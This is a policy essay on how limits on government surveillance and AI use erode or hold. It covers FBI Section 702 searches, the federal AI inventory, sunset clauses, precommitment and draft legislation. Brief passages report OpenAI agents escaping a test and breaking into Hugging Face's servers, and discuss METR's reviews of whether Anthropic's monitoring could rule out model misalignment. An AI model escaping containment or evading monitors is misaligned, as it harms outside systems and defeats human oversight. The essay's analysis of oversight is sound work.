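The FBI's searches of Section 702 data for Americans rose from 5,518 in the year to November 2024 to 7,413 in the following year. The share that returned any information fell from 38% to 28%, according to an FBI letter to Congress described in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans' data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025*. These figures imply that roughly 2,100 searches returned information in each year.

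| | Year to November 2024 | Year to November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 5,518 | 7,413 |
| Share returning information | 38% | 28% |
| Searches returning information | About 2,100 | About 2,080 |
| Searches returning nothing | About 3,420 | About 5,340 |

The FBI made almost 1,900 more searches but found information roughly as often as before. Agents would get this result if they had started searching on weaker grounds, so the indicator "more use, less yield" has clearly appeared. But several other explanations fit the same numbers.

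A search that returns nothing can still be useful. ODNI gives the example of a woman whose name and travel resemble a terrorist's. If a search shows that she is not the terrorist, the FBI can leave her alone. Someone who counted only searches that return information would consider that search a waste.

The 2024 figure may also have been unusually low because some staff became reluctant to search after the new law. The Justice Department inspector general's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) says several officials were very worried about missing threats as a result. If agents regained confidence in 2025, they would presumably have added less certain searches to the obvious ones they were already making, and the success rate would have fallen.

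Large batches of search terms could have had the same effect, since the FBI counts the whole batch if one term concerns an American. It ran 13 such batches in the year to November 2024 and 15 in the next six months. In 2025 they contained 3,486 searches. Batches could plausibly account for much of the rise, but these figures don't give their exact share, because the 3,486 includes duplicates and the total of 7,413 doesn't.

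Agents who lost the filter tool in early 2025 may have switched to searches that the FBI does count, which could explain some of the extra volume. The switch doesn't easily explain the lower yield, because everyone on the tool's list had already been in contact with a target. A smaller pool of data doesn't explain it either, since the FBI received messages from about 10,700 targets in 2024 and 10,600 in 2025.

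Agents' written reasons for their searches are better evidence than the totals. Justice Department reviewers examined 9,089 searches from the year after the new law and found that 127 had broken a rule. Many of the 127 involved typing errors or missing approvals, and agents ran only 18 of them without enough facts to expect foreign intelligence. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, later put compliance at 98.9%.

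These findings suggest that agents weren't searching on weaker grounds, at least in the searches the FBI counted. But the inspector general's review ended in April 2025, seven months before the end of the reporting year, and the reviewers had no records from the filter tool. Someone with a clearance could test this better by taking a random sample of the written reasons for searches from both years, removing the dates, and asking reviewers which were weaker.

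### What the public can see about AI

The best public record of how the US government uses AI is a yearly inventory. Most agencies must list their AI uses in it and tell the White House budget office (OMB) about any waivers from the rules for riskier systems, according to OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026).

The 2025 federal inventory lists 3,611 AI uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports a 105% rise, but Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports 69%. The percentages differ because they start from different totals. Government Executive uses a 2024 total of 1,757, while Brookings' percentage matches the total of about 2,133 in ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*.

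Even the lower figure partly reflects changes in reporting. NASA listed 425 uses, up roughly 2,260% in a year according to FedScoop, which implies that it started with about 18. Its increase alone accounts for more than a quarter of the government's increase over the higher 2024 total. NASA is unlikely to have adopted 400 systems in a year, so much of that jump probably came from listing tools it already had. But OMB let agencies report common commercial tools separately in 2025, which may have hidden some real growth. In a narrower count, GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that generative AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024.

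The inventory gives better evidence that terms have been redefined. The Biden administration required extra information about any system affecting rights or safety that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. Under Trump, the equivalent label is "high-impact", and it covers a system only if its output is "the principal basis" for a decision. Software that sets the order in which an FBI office reads tips could strongly influence an investigation without being the principal basis for any decision.

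Brookings could match a little over 1,000 uses between the 2024 and 2025 lists. Of those that carried the old label, 175 became high-impact and 32 lost their special status, including nine that the Justice Department uses in law enforcement. Agencies justified more than half of the 32 changes by saying that the system wasn't the principal basis for a decision. Eight uses without the old label also became high-impact. The new definition seems to have narrowed the category only modestly, and some of the 32 may not have needed the old label.

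Agencies also interpret the new words differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement decided that systems weren't high-impact if their output wasn't the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, kept the high-impact label on systems whose output was not the "sole basis" for action. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), an independent database, lists 445 high-impact uses and another 110 that agencies had presumed high-impact but then decided were not. Rapid growth in that second number in later years would merit investigation.

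The inventory is less informative about whether agencies follow the rules. More than 85% of the entries for high-impact systems already in use lack some of the required information about safeguards. The agency may have tested the system without filling in the form, or may never have tested it. Counting waivers would measure exceptions more directly, but one year's list can't show whether their number is growing or whether officials keep renewing the same ones.

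Developers' own documents can show some of the other indicators. Anyone can compare dated copies of a usage policy, and by doing so The Intercept discovered within two days that OpenAI had removed its ban on military use. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has logged such changes at several companies, and the Future of Life Institute grades developers on their safety practices. Both groups depend heavily on what companies publish, so they are unlikely to notice when staff start interpreting an unchanged policy more loosely.

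Contract amendments can reveal exceptions that a public policy doesn't mention. The Pentagon's request for a model with "minimal refusal rates" became public this way, but only after a lawsuit, and many passages were blacked out. OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on accounts they have banned for fraud, hacking and similar misuse. These reports show that the companies enforce their rules against criminals, but they are weak evidence of whether the companies do the same with government customers, especially on classified networks.

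The largest gap is in national security. The Defense Department and some intelligence agencies don't have to contribute to the inventory, and other agencies can leave out national security uses, so even the Maven Smart System can go unlisted. Outsiders can find out a fair amount about AI in benefits offices and hospitals, but much less about AI in targeting and surveillance, where the earlier cases suggest they would most need the information.

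### Three dismissals at OpenAI

How an institution treats objectors is often easy to observe but hard to interpret. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The researchers published a letter a week later denying that they had mishandled sensitive information, and OpenAI defended the dismissals the next day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

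The dispute followed an incident in July, when OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies to preserve people's ability to monitor AI systems. The letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

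OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, notes that the company didn't give more specific reasons.

Both accounts fit the public facts. An AI company has good reasons to protect its secrets, and people whose job is to work with outsiders are more likely than other staff to share too much by mistake. They are also the people a company would want to remove if it found outside scrutiny inconvenient. Both could be partly true if OpenAI enforced a real rule more strictly against people who had annoyed it.

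It would help to know how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar material, but a company can rarely publish that without exposing the people involved. OpenAI's later conduct may be more informative. The researchers urged the company to keep its promises to admit outside safety monitors and to preserve the ability to monitor advanced models. If it weakens those promises, the dismissals will look more like an early sign that limits are eroding.

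The reasons for other firings have been clearer. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he fired the military's top lawyers because he didn't want "roadblocks". The employees Google fired in 2024 had held sit-ins, so their actions were public, even if people disagreed about the punishment.

A dismissal can also distort later evidence. The researchers wrote that OpenAI's communications about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". If they are right, staff will raise fewer objections, and an outsider who counts objections might conclude that there was less to object to.

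### Hindsight, gaming and limits that held

The drone and surveillance cases aren't a fair test of the eight indicators, because the indicators came from those cases. Hindsight bias makes the problem worse, since people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The CIA director's power to add names to a list looks like an obvious warning now, but in the autumn of 2001 it could have passed for ordinary delegation in an emergency.

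Nobody knows how often limits on AI erode, or how often a given indicator appears in programmes where they erode and in programmes where they hold. An example with invented numbers shows why all three rates matter. Suppose that limits erode in 20 out of 100 programmes, and that an indicator appears in 80% of those 20 and 30% of the other 80. Someone who studied only the failures would find it in 16 out of 20 and think it a strong predictor. But it would also appear in 24 programmes whose limits held, so only 16 of its 40 appearances, or 40%, would be followed by erosion.

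Organisations may also change their behaviour once they know what outsiders are counting. An agency that wants fewer high-impact systems on its list can add a brief human review, so that the software is no longer the principal basis for a decision. A developer can write a policy so vague that its text never needs to change. A count can also mislead without anyone intending it, as with the FBI's filter tool, which agents may simply have found convenient. A falling count could even be bad news if, as officials feared, agents had become too reluctant to search. It is harder to make several measures look better at once, so an observer should compare the volume of use with its results and with the written reasons for it.

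The most useful addition would be cases where the signs appeared and the limit survived. One is the ban on assassination, which kept much of its force for 16 years after officials discussed narrowing it in 1985.

The FBI may be another example. After the 2024 law, it required a lawyer to approve every search for an American, although the law also allowed a supervisor to do so. It then considered letting some supervisors who weren't lawyers approve searches, which would have saved time in busy offices. Dan Bongino, then the deputy director, decided against it, but the FBI said it might reconsider. The inspector general advised the FBI to study the likely effect on compliance before making the change, and that recommendation was still open in February 2026.

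A less encouraging sign came in March 2025, when the FBI told staff of its long-understaffed internal audit office that the office would lose its own assistant director and become part of a larger division. Compliance was high at the time, so the change could be harmless.

Researchers will often find no record of limits that held. Paul Abbate, the FBI's deputy director until January 2025, told the inspector general that he had turned down several of the sensitive searches that needed his approval, some because agents could get the information in a less intrusive way. Another witness remembered "two or three" refusals. When the inspector general asked for examples, the FBI couldn't supply any because it tracks only the requests it approves.

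## How to make commitments hold

The FBI could start recording refused searches tomorrow and stop the day after. A limit is more likely to last if the people who would gain from dropping it can't do so alone. This is the purpose of precommitment, which means acting now to make it harder or less attractive to change one's conduct later.

### Binding oneself and binding others

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how giving up a choice can strengthen someone's position. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay no more than $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe that $16,000 is the limit. So the buyer makes a binding bet of $5,000 with a third party that he won't pay more than that. Buying the house for $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him, so the seller has to take his limit seriously.

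The bet works only if the buyer can't cancel it, the seller knows about it, and somebody collects the money. A person owed $5,000 usually will collect it. Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause training was public, but the company could cancel it without owing anybody anything.

Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, studied people who bind themselves against their own future wishes. His model was Homer's Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens even though their song lured sailors to their deaths. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any later order to release him. In *Ulysses Revisited* (2009), Elster describes how people bind themselves by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, delaying it, or avoiding learning that it exists. An agency could similarly delete a store of data, agree to a penalty for misusing it, wait 30 days before approving a new use, or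 keep most of its staff from knowing about the data.

Elster once thought that societies bound themselves by writing constitutions, much as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast. He came to doubt this, largely because his friend Jens Arup Seip, a historian, had commented that nobody in politics tries to bind himself, "only to bind others". In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster called that too stark but closer to the truth than the self-binding view. He pointed out that even Ulysses constrained others, by putting wax in his rowers' ears.

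Most of the limits on surveillance and AI fit Seip's comment. Congress restricted the FBI rather than itself. Israel's negotiators bound Google and Amazon, while the Pentagon and Anthropic each wanted terms that would restrict the other. Even when an organisation limits itself, as the tax office did, the director who made the promise may retire and leave a successor to keep it.

In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the sailors knew to follow Ulysses's original order to keep him bound rather than his later pleas for release. He had given the order clearly before the danger began, and the wax in their ears kept them from hearing the song that had changed his mind. An official who approves new uses of a tool has no such protection if their own targets depend on it. The person who enforces limits on a tool should therefore be able to do their job without it.

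### Six kinds of limit

| Instrument | Who can change it | Who can detect a breach | Who can enforce it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company | Its staff, and outsiders it lets in | The company | The company rewrites it when it becomes expensive |
| Contract | Both parties, unless one has a right to change it alone | The customer, and the supplier if it can see the use | Either party, by suspending service or suing | The customer demands "any lawful use" or finds another supplier |
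| Executive order | The president | Officials and inspectors | The president and senior officials | A successor cancels it, or lawyers narrow its terms in secret |
| Statute | Congress, usually with the president | Inspectors, courts, Congress and journalists | Courts, and Congress through the budget | Vague words and exceptions let agencies read it loosely |
| Court approval | Judges, within limits set by Congress | Judges, mostly from what the government reports | Judges, by refusing permission | Judges hear one side or learn of a problem late |
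| Technical restriction | Whoever controls the software | Testers, and anyone who can read the logs | The software blocks the use automatically | Staff find a way round it, or the operator replaces the software |

The 1976 order on assassination lasted for decades although presidents could have cancelled it at any time, so the instruments that last aren't always the hardest to change. The table does suggest combining instruments that fail for different reasons. The FBI's searches for Americans fell steeply after new software required agents to opt in to searching Section 702 data and a statute then tightened the approval rules. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), each search now gets one review beforehand and two audits afterwards. Outside lawyers must also take part in the FISA Court's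 yearly review, so the judges no longer hear only from the government.

According to the same report, however, searches involving politicians, journalists, religious groups and similarly sensitive subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. Some may have been attempts to protect people from foreign threats, and the count doesn't show how many were justified. But a steep fall in total searches can hide a rise in the ones that most worry the public.

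### What expiry dates have achieved

British legislators have often paid little attention to the renewal debates required by sunset clauses, which are meant to make them reconsider a power once the panic has passed. A 2001 law let the government detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. When the House of Lords debated its renewal in 2003, only four members spoke, including the minister who had proposed it, according to the University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses*. In 2006, only 13 MPs attended the first debate on renewing control orders, which let ministers restrict the movements of unconvicted suspects. Parliamentary rules often limited these debates to an hour and a half.

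In 2016 Parliament renewed the powers that had replaced control orders, extending them for another five years without a debate in the full House of Commons. A small committee considered the renewal instead, and the Labour opposition supported it. The PSA Parliaments Group's *Sunset clauses in anti-terrorism laws* (2016) calls this a very low point in an existing decline in scrutiny.

Similar doubts arose in Australia about the powers of ASIO, the domestic security agency, to question and detain people. Blackbourn and McGarrity (2016), in *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security*, predicted from past experience that the expiry date and official review would have little effect. They were partly right. In 2020 the Australian parliament repealed the detention power, which ASIO had never used, but kept compulsory questioning and extended it to more kinds of threat. This fits the dependence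 explanation, since unused powers are easier to give up.

The American record is more mixed. Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament* notes that the Patriot Act included a sunset clause set for the end of 2005. In 2006 Congress made 14 of the 16 expiring provisions permanent. Section 215, the basis for collecting phone records in bulk, was one of the two that kept an expiry date. In 2015 that date helped reformers end the bulk collection, because Congress couldn't avoid a vote.

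Lauenroth (2025), in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, uses Section 702 as evidence that repeated renewals encourage deliberation. The 2001 authorisation for war against al-Qaeda and the 2002 one for Iraq had no expiry dates. Lauenroth argues that with expiry dates, the 2001 law would almost certainly have narrowed over time and the 2002 law would have ended. "Almost certainly" seems too strong given the British renewals, where legislators had the same opportunity and hardly used it.

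Expiry dates worked best when legislators had fresh evidence and enough of them were willing to vote no. In 2015 Congress had Edward Snowden's leaks and a hostile court ruling, and in 2024 it had a long record of improper FBI searches. Britain's Parliament renewed its detention powers after little debate in 2003, but the country's highest court ruled in December 2004 that they breached human rights, and Parliament replaced them the following March.

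The Global Democracy Coalition's *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* treats reviews of emergency law as central to whether sunset clauses work. A deadline can prompt a review. The oversight board's staff published their study of Section 702 just before the April 2026 deadline, but the board didn't have enough members to vote on it. A government can therefore weaken a review by leaving an oversight body's seats empty, even if it keeps the expiry date.

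An expiry date can help a harsh law pass, because doubters can tell themselves it is temporary. Expiry also puts little pressure on an agency if its work continues afterwards, as the Section 702 lapse showed. An effective expiry clause would require an independent report before the renewal vote, keep the renewal out of larger bills, and stop the activity on the day the power ends.

### What outside evaluators can see

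Anthropic has given outsiders unusually good access to information about the dangers of its models. Its main evaluator is METR, which also investigated OpenAI's escaped agents. In March 2026, for the *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), Anthropic showed METR five passages that it had withheld from the public. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support the claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

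Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

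The reviewers had the internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. That uncertainty matters more for future models than for the ones they reviewed, because the main reassurance was the models' limited capability, and new models keep getting more capable.

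This was a fairly light review, based only on the internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto it or black out any part, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments and says these changes did not alter its conclusions.

On 15 October, Anthropic greatly widened METR's access, giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, along with office space and computers, according to a Japanese news report by Kanehiro Akinai (2026). Anthropic also gave up any veto over publication of METR's risk analysis.

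The first results appeared on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster.

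Wider access therefore gave METR a better view but left the public with less evidence to check. METR could tell readers what kind of evidence was missing and whether its conclusions depended on it. But it also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can't judge which is best without seeing the evidence, so they have to trust METR.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building shared with some of them. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job, and notes that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives. METR's public disagreements with Anthropic are evidence that it can still judge the company independently. But Gyges is right that its authority depends on Anthropic. Anthropic's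 chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank has no power to remove those supervisors.

Anthropic can also change the threshold that METR checks. The August report lists an updated threshold for automated AI research as a change since the previous report. The update may have been sensible, but an evaluator would also need to test the models against the old threshold to see whether the limit had shifted.

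### Reducing dependence itself

An evaluator can report a breach, but a customer that can't do without the tool may keep using it anyway. Customers can prevent this by preserving other ways to do the work.

The tax office could start by testing a fallback. For one week each quarter, inspectors in one district would choose returns without seeing the program's list. The office would then run the program on the same returns and compare how much fraud each method found. Measuring the results matters because the Polish doctors seemed to lose skill even though they did many examinations without AI.

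In the third year of the earlier model, the limit would hold with 5 units to spare if regular practice kept the cost of obeying it to 25. The office should pay for the practice out of the program's budget, so that nobody can expand the program while cutting the fallback.

Portable data would let the office move its records, scores and inspectors' notes to another program. The office should try a full export every year, because a promise that the data can move is unreliable until someone has checked that another program can read them. Moving data is often easier than replacing the software that depends on a program. Unit 8200 reportedly moved a huge store of recordings within days, but the US Marine Corps would have to replace a whole reporting app if it lost Maven.

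A second supplier helps only if its product does some of the work. If it handles a fifth of the returns, some staff know how to use it and the office knows how well it performs. An unused contract provides neither. The Pentagon learned this when it had only one large language model on its classified networks.

A rehearsed shutdown tests all of these arrangements together. The office would switch the program off for a day, first with a warning and later without one. It would record which tasks stopped, how long the staff took to switch over, and which other agencies ran into trouble. The results should go to the person who approves new uses of the program. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *AI #157* that the Pentagon should have found out how disruptive losing Anthropic would be before threatening the company. A rehearsal would have given the Pentagon a much better idea of that disruption.

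### When the customer can replace the supplier

These arrangements protect a customer from being trapped by a supplier, but they also make it easier to replace a supplier that refuses a harmful use.

Suppose a supplier won't let an agency use its model to profile protesters. If the agency can switch to another model in a week, the refusal delays the profiling by a week. If switching takes two years, the refusal protects the protesters for much longer, but the supplier can also raise its prices or object to legitimate work during that time. The Pentagon needed roughly seven months to replace Claude on its classified networks, which was a serious inconvenience but not long enough to preserve Anthropic's limits.

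No switching time solves this problem, because the delay that protects the limit also exposes the customer. The limit works better when it applies to the agency's conduct rather than to one supplier's product. If a statute bans the profiling whichever model the agency uses, the agency can change suppliers freely without escaping the ban.

Where no such law exists, a contract can offer some protection. It could let the supplier block a listed use immediately but require the supplier to keep providing everything else for six months, so that a commander wouldn't lose a map in the middle of an operation. If an agency replaced a supplier over a use limit, it could also be required to tell the legislature why. The agency might still get the use it wanted, but legislators would know and could object.

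### A vague limit, redrafted

An agency might promise not to use AI "for inappropriate mass surveillance" and to keep "appropriate human oversight". The agency itself would decide what was appropriate, and nobody in particular would have to check. A stronger version could go like this:

1. **Ban.** The agency will not use AI to profile a person in the United States unless it has recorded specific facts that connect that person to an authorised investigation. This applies to data from any source, including data the agency has bought.
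2. **Terms.** To "profile" means to combine records in order to infer where a person goes, whom they meet or what they believe. A "person" includes the unnamed user of a phone or account. A request counts whether the user types a name or picks one from a list.
3. **Approver.** The agency's chief privacy officer must approve each profile beforehand and may not delegate the decision. If someone's life is in danger, staff may act first, but they must delete the profile unless the officer approves it within 48 hours.
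4. **Logs.** The system records every request, the facts behind it and the decision, including refusals. Users cannot edit the log.
5. **Audit.** An auditor appointed by the legislature checks a random sample of 200 profiles every six months and may publish the number and type of breaches without the agency's consent.
6. **Expiry.** Permission to make profiles ends after one year unless the legislature renews it after reading the audits. If it ends, the agency stops profiling that day and seals existing profiles. The ban itself does not expire.
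7. **Breach.** If more than 1% of the sampled profiles lacked approval, the supplier switches off profiling within 24 hours, and it stays off until the auditor confirms that the agency has fixed the problem. Other functions continue. Any replacement supplier must accept the same terms.

Several of these details come from earlier failures. The definition of a request covers tools like the FBI's filter, and logging refusals would show whether the approver ever says no. The permission expires instead of the ban because, if the ban expired, a deadlocked legislature would remove the protection by doing nothing.

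The 1% threshold allows for honest mistakes. If staff skipped approval for 3% of all profiles, a random sample of 200 would have about a 94% chance of exceeding the threshold. If they skipped it for only 0.5%, the chance would be about 8%. These figures assume that the log is complete, so the auditor should also look for tools that the log doesn't cover.

The new wording would stop the agency from profiling a whole city with purchased phone data, because it would require specific facts about each resident. It would also rule out profiling 5,000 people at a protest, which is a harder case, because attending a protest doesn't connect someone to an investigation. But it would block some searches that most people would want. After three bombings, for example, detectives might want to find any phone that was near all three. They would have no facts about its owner beforehand, so the legislature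 would have to add a narrow exception for such searches.

The privacy officer is a weak point because the agency pays the officer's salary and may decide the officer's promotions. A judge would be more independent but slower. The approver also needs enough time to read each request, or approval could become as automatic as it was for the coders who clicked through Claude Code's prompts.

### Bills in Congress

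Several US senators tried in 2026 to put limits on military AI into law. Adam Schiff was drafting rules on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance in March (Axios, *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying*, 2026). On 17 March, Elissa Slotkin introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which went to the Armed Services Committee the same day (WTFVote, *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, 2026).

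Slotkin's bill would ban the Defense Department from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would also ban the department from using AI to monitor, track or profile people in the United States without an "individualized, articulable legal basis". The surveillance ban would apply "regardless of the origin of the data used", so it would cover purchased data, which the Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms do not rule out using.

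Another sentence bans AI monitoring "solely for the purpose" of targeting activities that the First Amendment protects. The word "solely" weakens the ban, because an agency watching a protest could usually say that it was also looking for violence. It would still need an individual legal basis for each person.

Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill restricts autonomous weapons less than her office's press release suggests. *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026) describes a ban on autonomous weapons killing people without human authorisation, but the bill requires "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision", a phrase it doesn't define. The defence secretary could waive this requirement for up to a year at a time, but would have to certify that extraordinary circumstances required the waiver and that the weapon made errors no more often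 than trained people doing the same job.

The waiver has some good safeguards. The secretary can't delegate the decision and must notify Congress within five days. The department must also notify Congress if it substantially changes a weapon's targets or the setting in which it operates. The bill ties other uses of AI in autonomous weapons to a Pentagon directive as it stood on 25 January 2023, so the department couldn't loosen that rule by rewriting the directive. But the bill doesn't require outside audits or set a penalty for breaches, and it wouldn't apply to the FBI or other civilian agencies.

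In June Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, which covers the same three subjects. No other senator had yet joined it, and she planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the annual defence bill, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026). González, a critic, told Responsible Statecraft that it was misleading to suggest the legislation would "prohibit" the military's use of AI. Slotkin's waiver partly supports that criticism.

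The defence bill offered limits on AI their best chance of passing. In NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*, Slotkin said that such limits were in the Senate committee's starting text, which she took as a sign of support from both parties. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee later approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. In early December Congress was still working on the bill, so these rules were not yet law. If they pass this way, they will benefit from the same must-pass bill that privacy groups didn't want Congress to use to renew Section 702.

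### Rigid rules and elected governments

Strict limits can frustrate voters as well as officials. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks why a framework written two centuries ago should have so much power over people today. His answer, according to *Constitutional precommitment* (2009), was that a democratic community places constitutional limits on itself. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron disagreed, and many scholars think he won the argument. He argued that citizens who want to change a constitution may simply hold a different, sober view, unlike Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast because he knew the Sirens would cloud his judgement.

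In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster quotes Spinoza, who admired the ancient Persians because even their kings couldn't repeal an established law. Spinoza's evidence was the Book of Daniel, in which officials persuade King Darius to sign a decree against praying to anyone but him. They then use the decree to have Daniel thrown to the lions. The king wants to save Daniel but can't change his own law. The story supports Seip's point, because the officials bound the king in order to destroy a rival.

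Limits on AI use don't need to be as rigid as a constitution. A statute would stop a defence secretary from changing the rules alone, but a newly elected Congress could still repeal it. Waldron's objection therefore has much less force against an ordinary law than against a constitution. It has some force against a contract that outlasts the government that signed it, which is a reason to give such contracts an end date.

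Companies make a similar case for flexibility. Amodei used it to defend Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Elster's device of delay can make a company's promises more reliable while leaving it some flexibility. If Anthropic had to publish any weaker policy 60 days before it took effect, the company could still change its mind, but employees, customers and evaluators would have time to object.

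Delay is most useful when people made the original decision calmly and are now under pressure to abandon it. *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster, 2003) examines the traditional idea that people precommit when calm to prevent themselves from making heated decisions later. The heated decision can also come first. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, and some of the calmer decisions came years later. Powers granted in a panic should be easier to end than limits adopted after a long debate.

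Some strict rules should also change because technology has improved. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated checker blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did. A law requiring a person to approve every command from an AI agent would have seemed prudent in 2025, but it would have kept the weaker method in place. A better rule would specify what share of dangerous commands a system must block in an independent test and let developers choose how to meet it.
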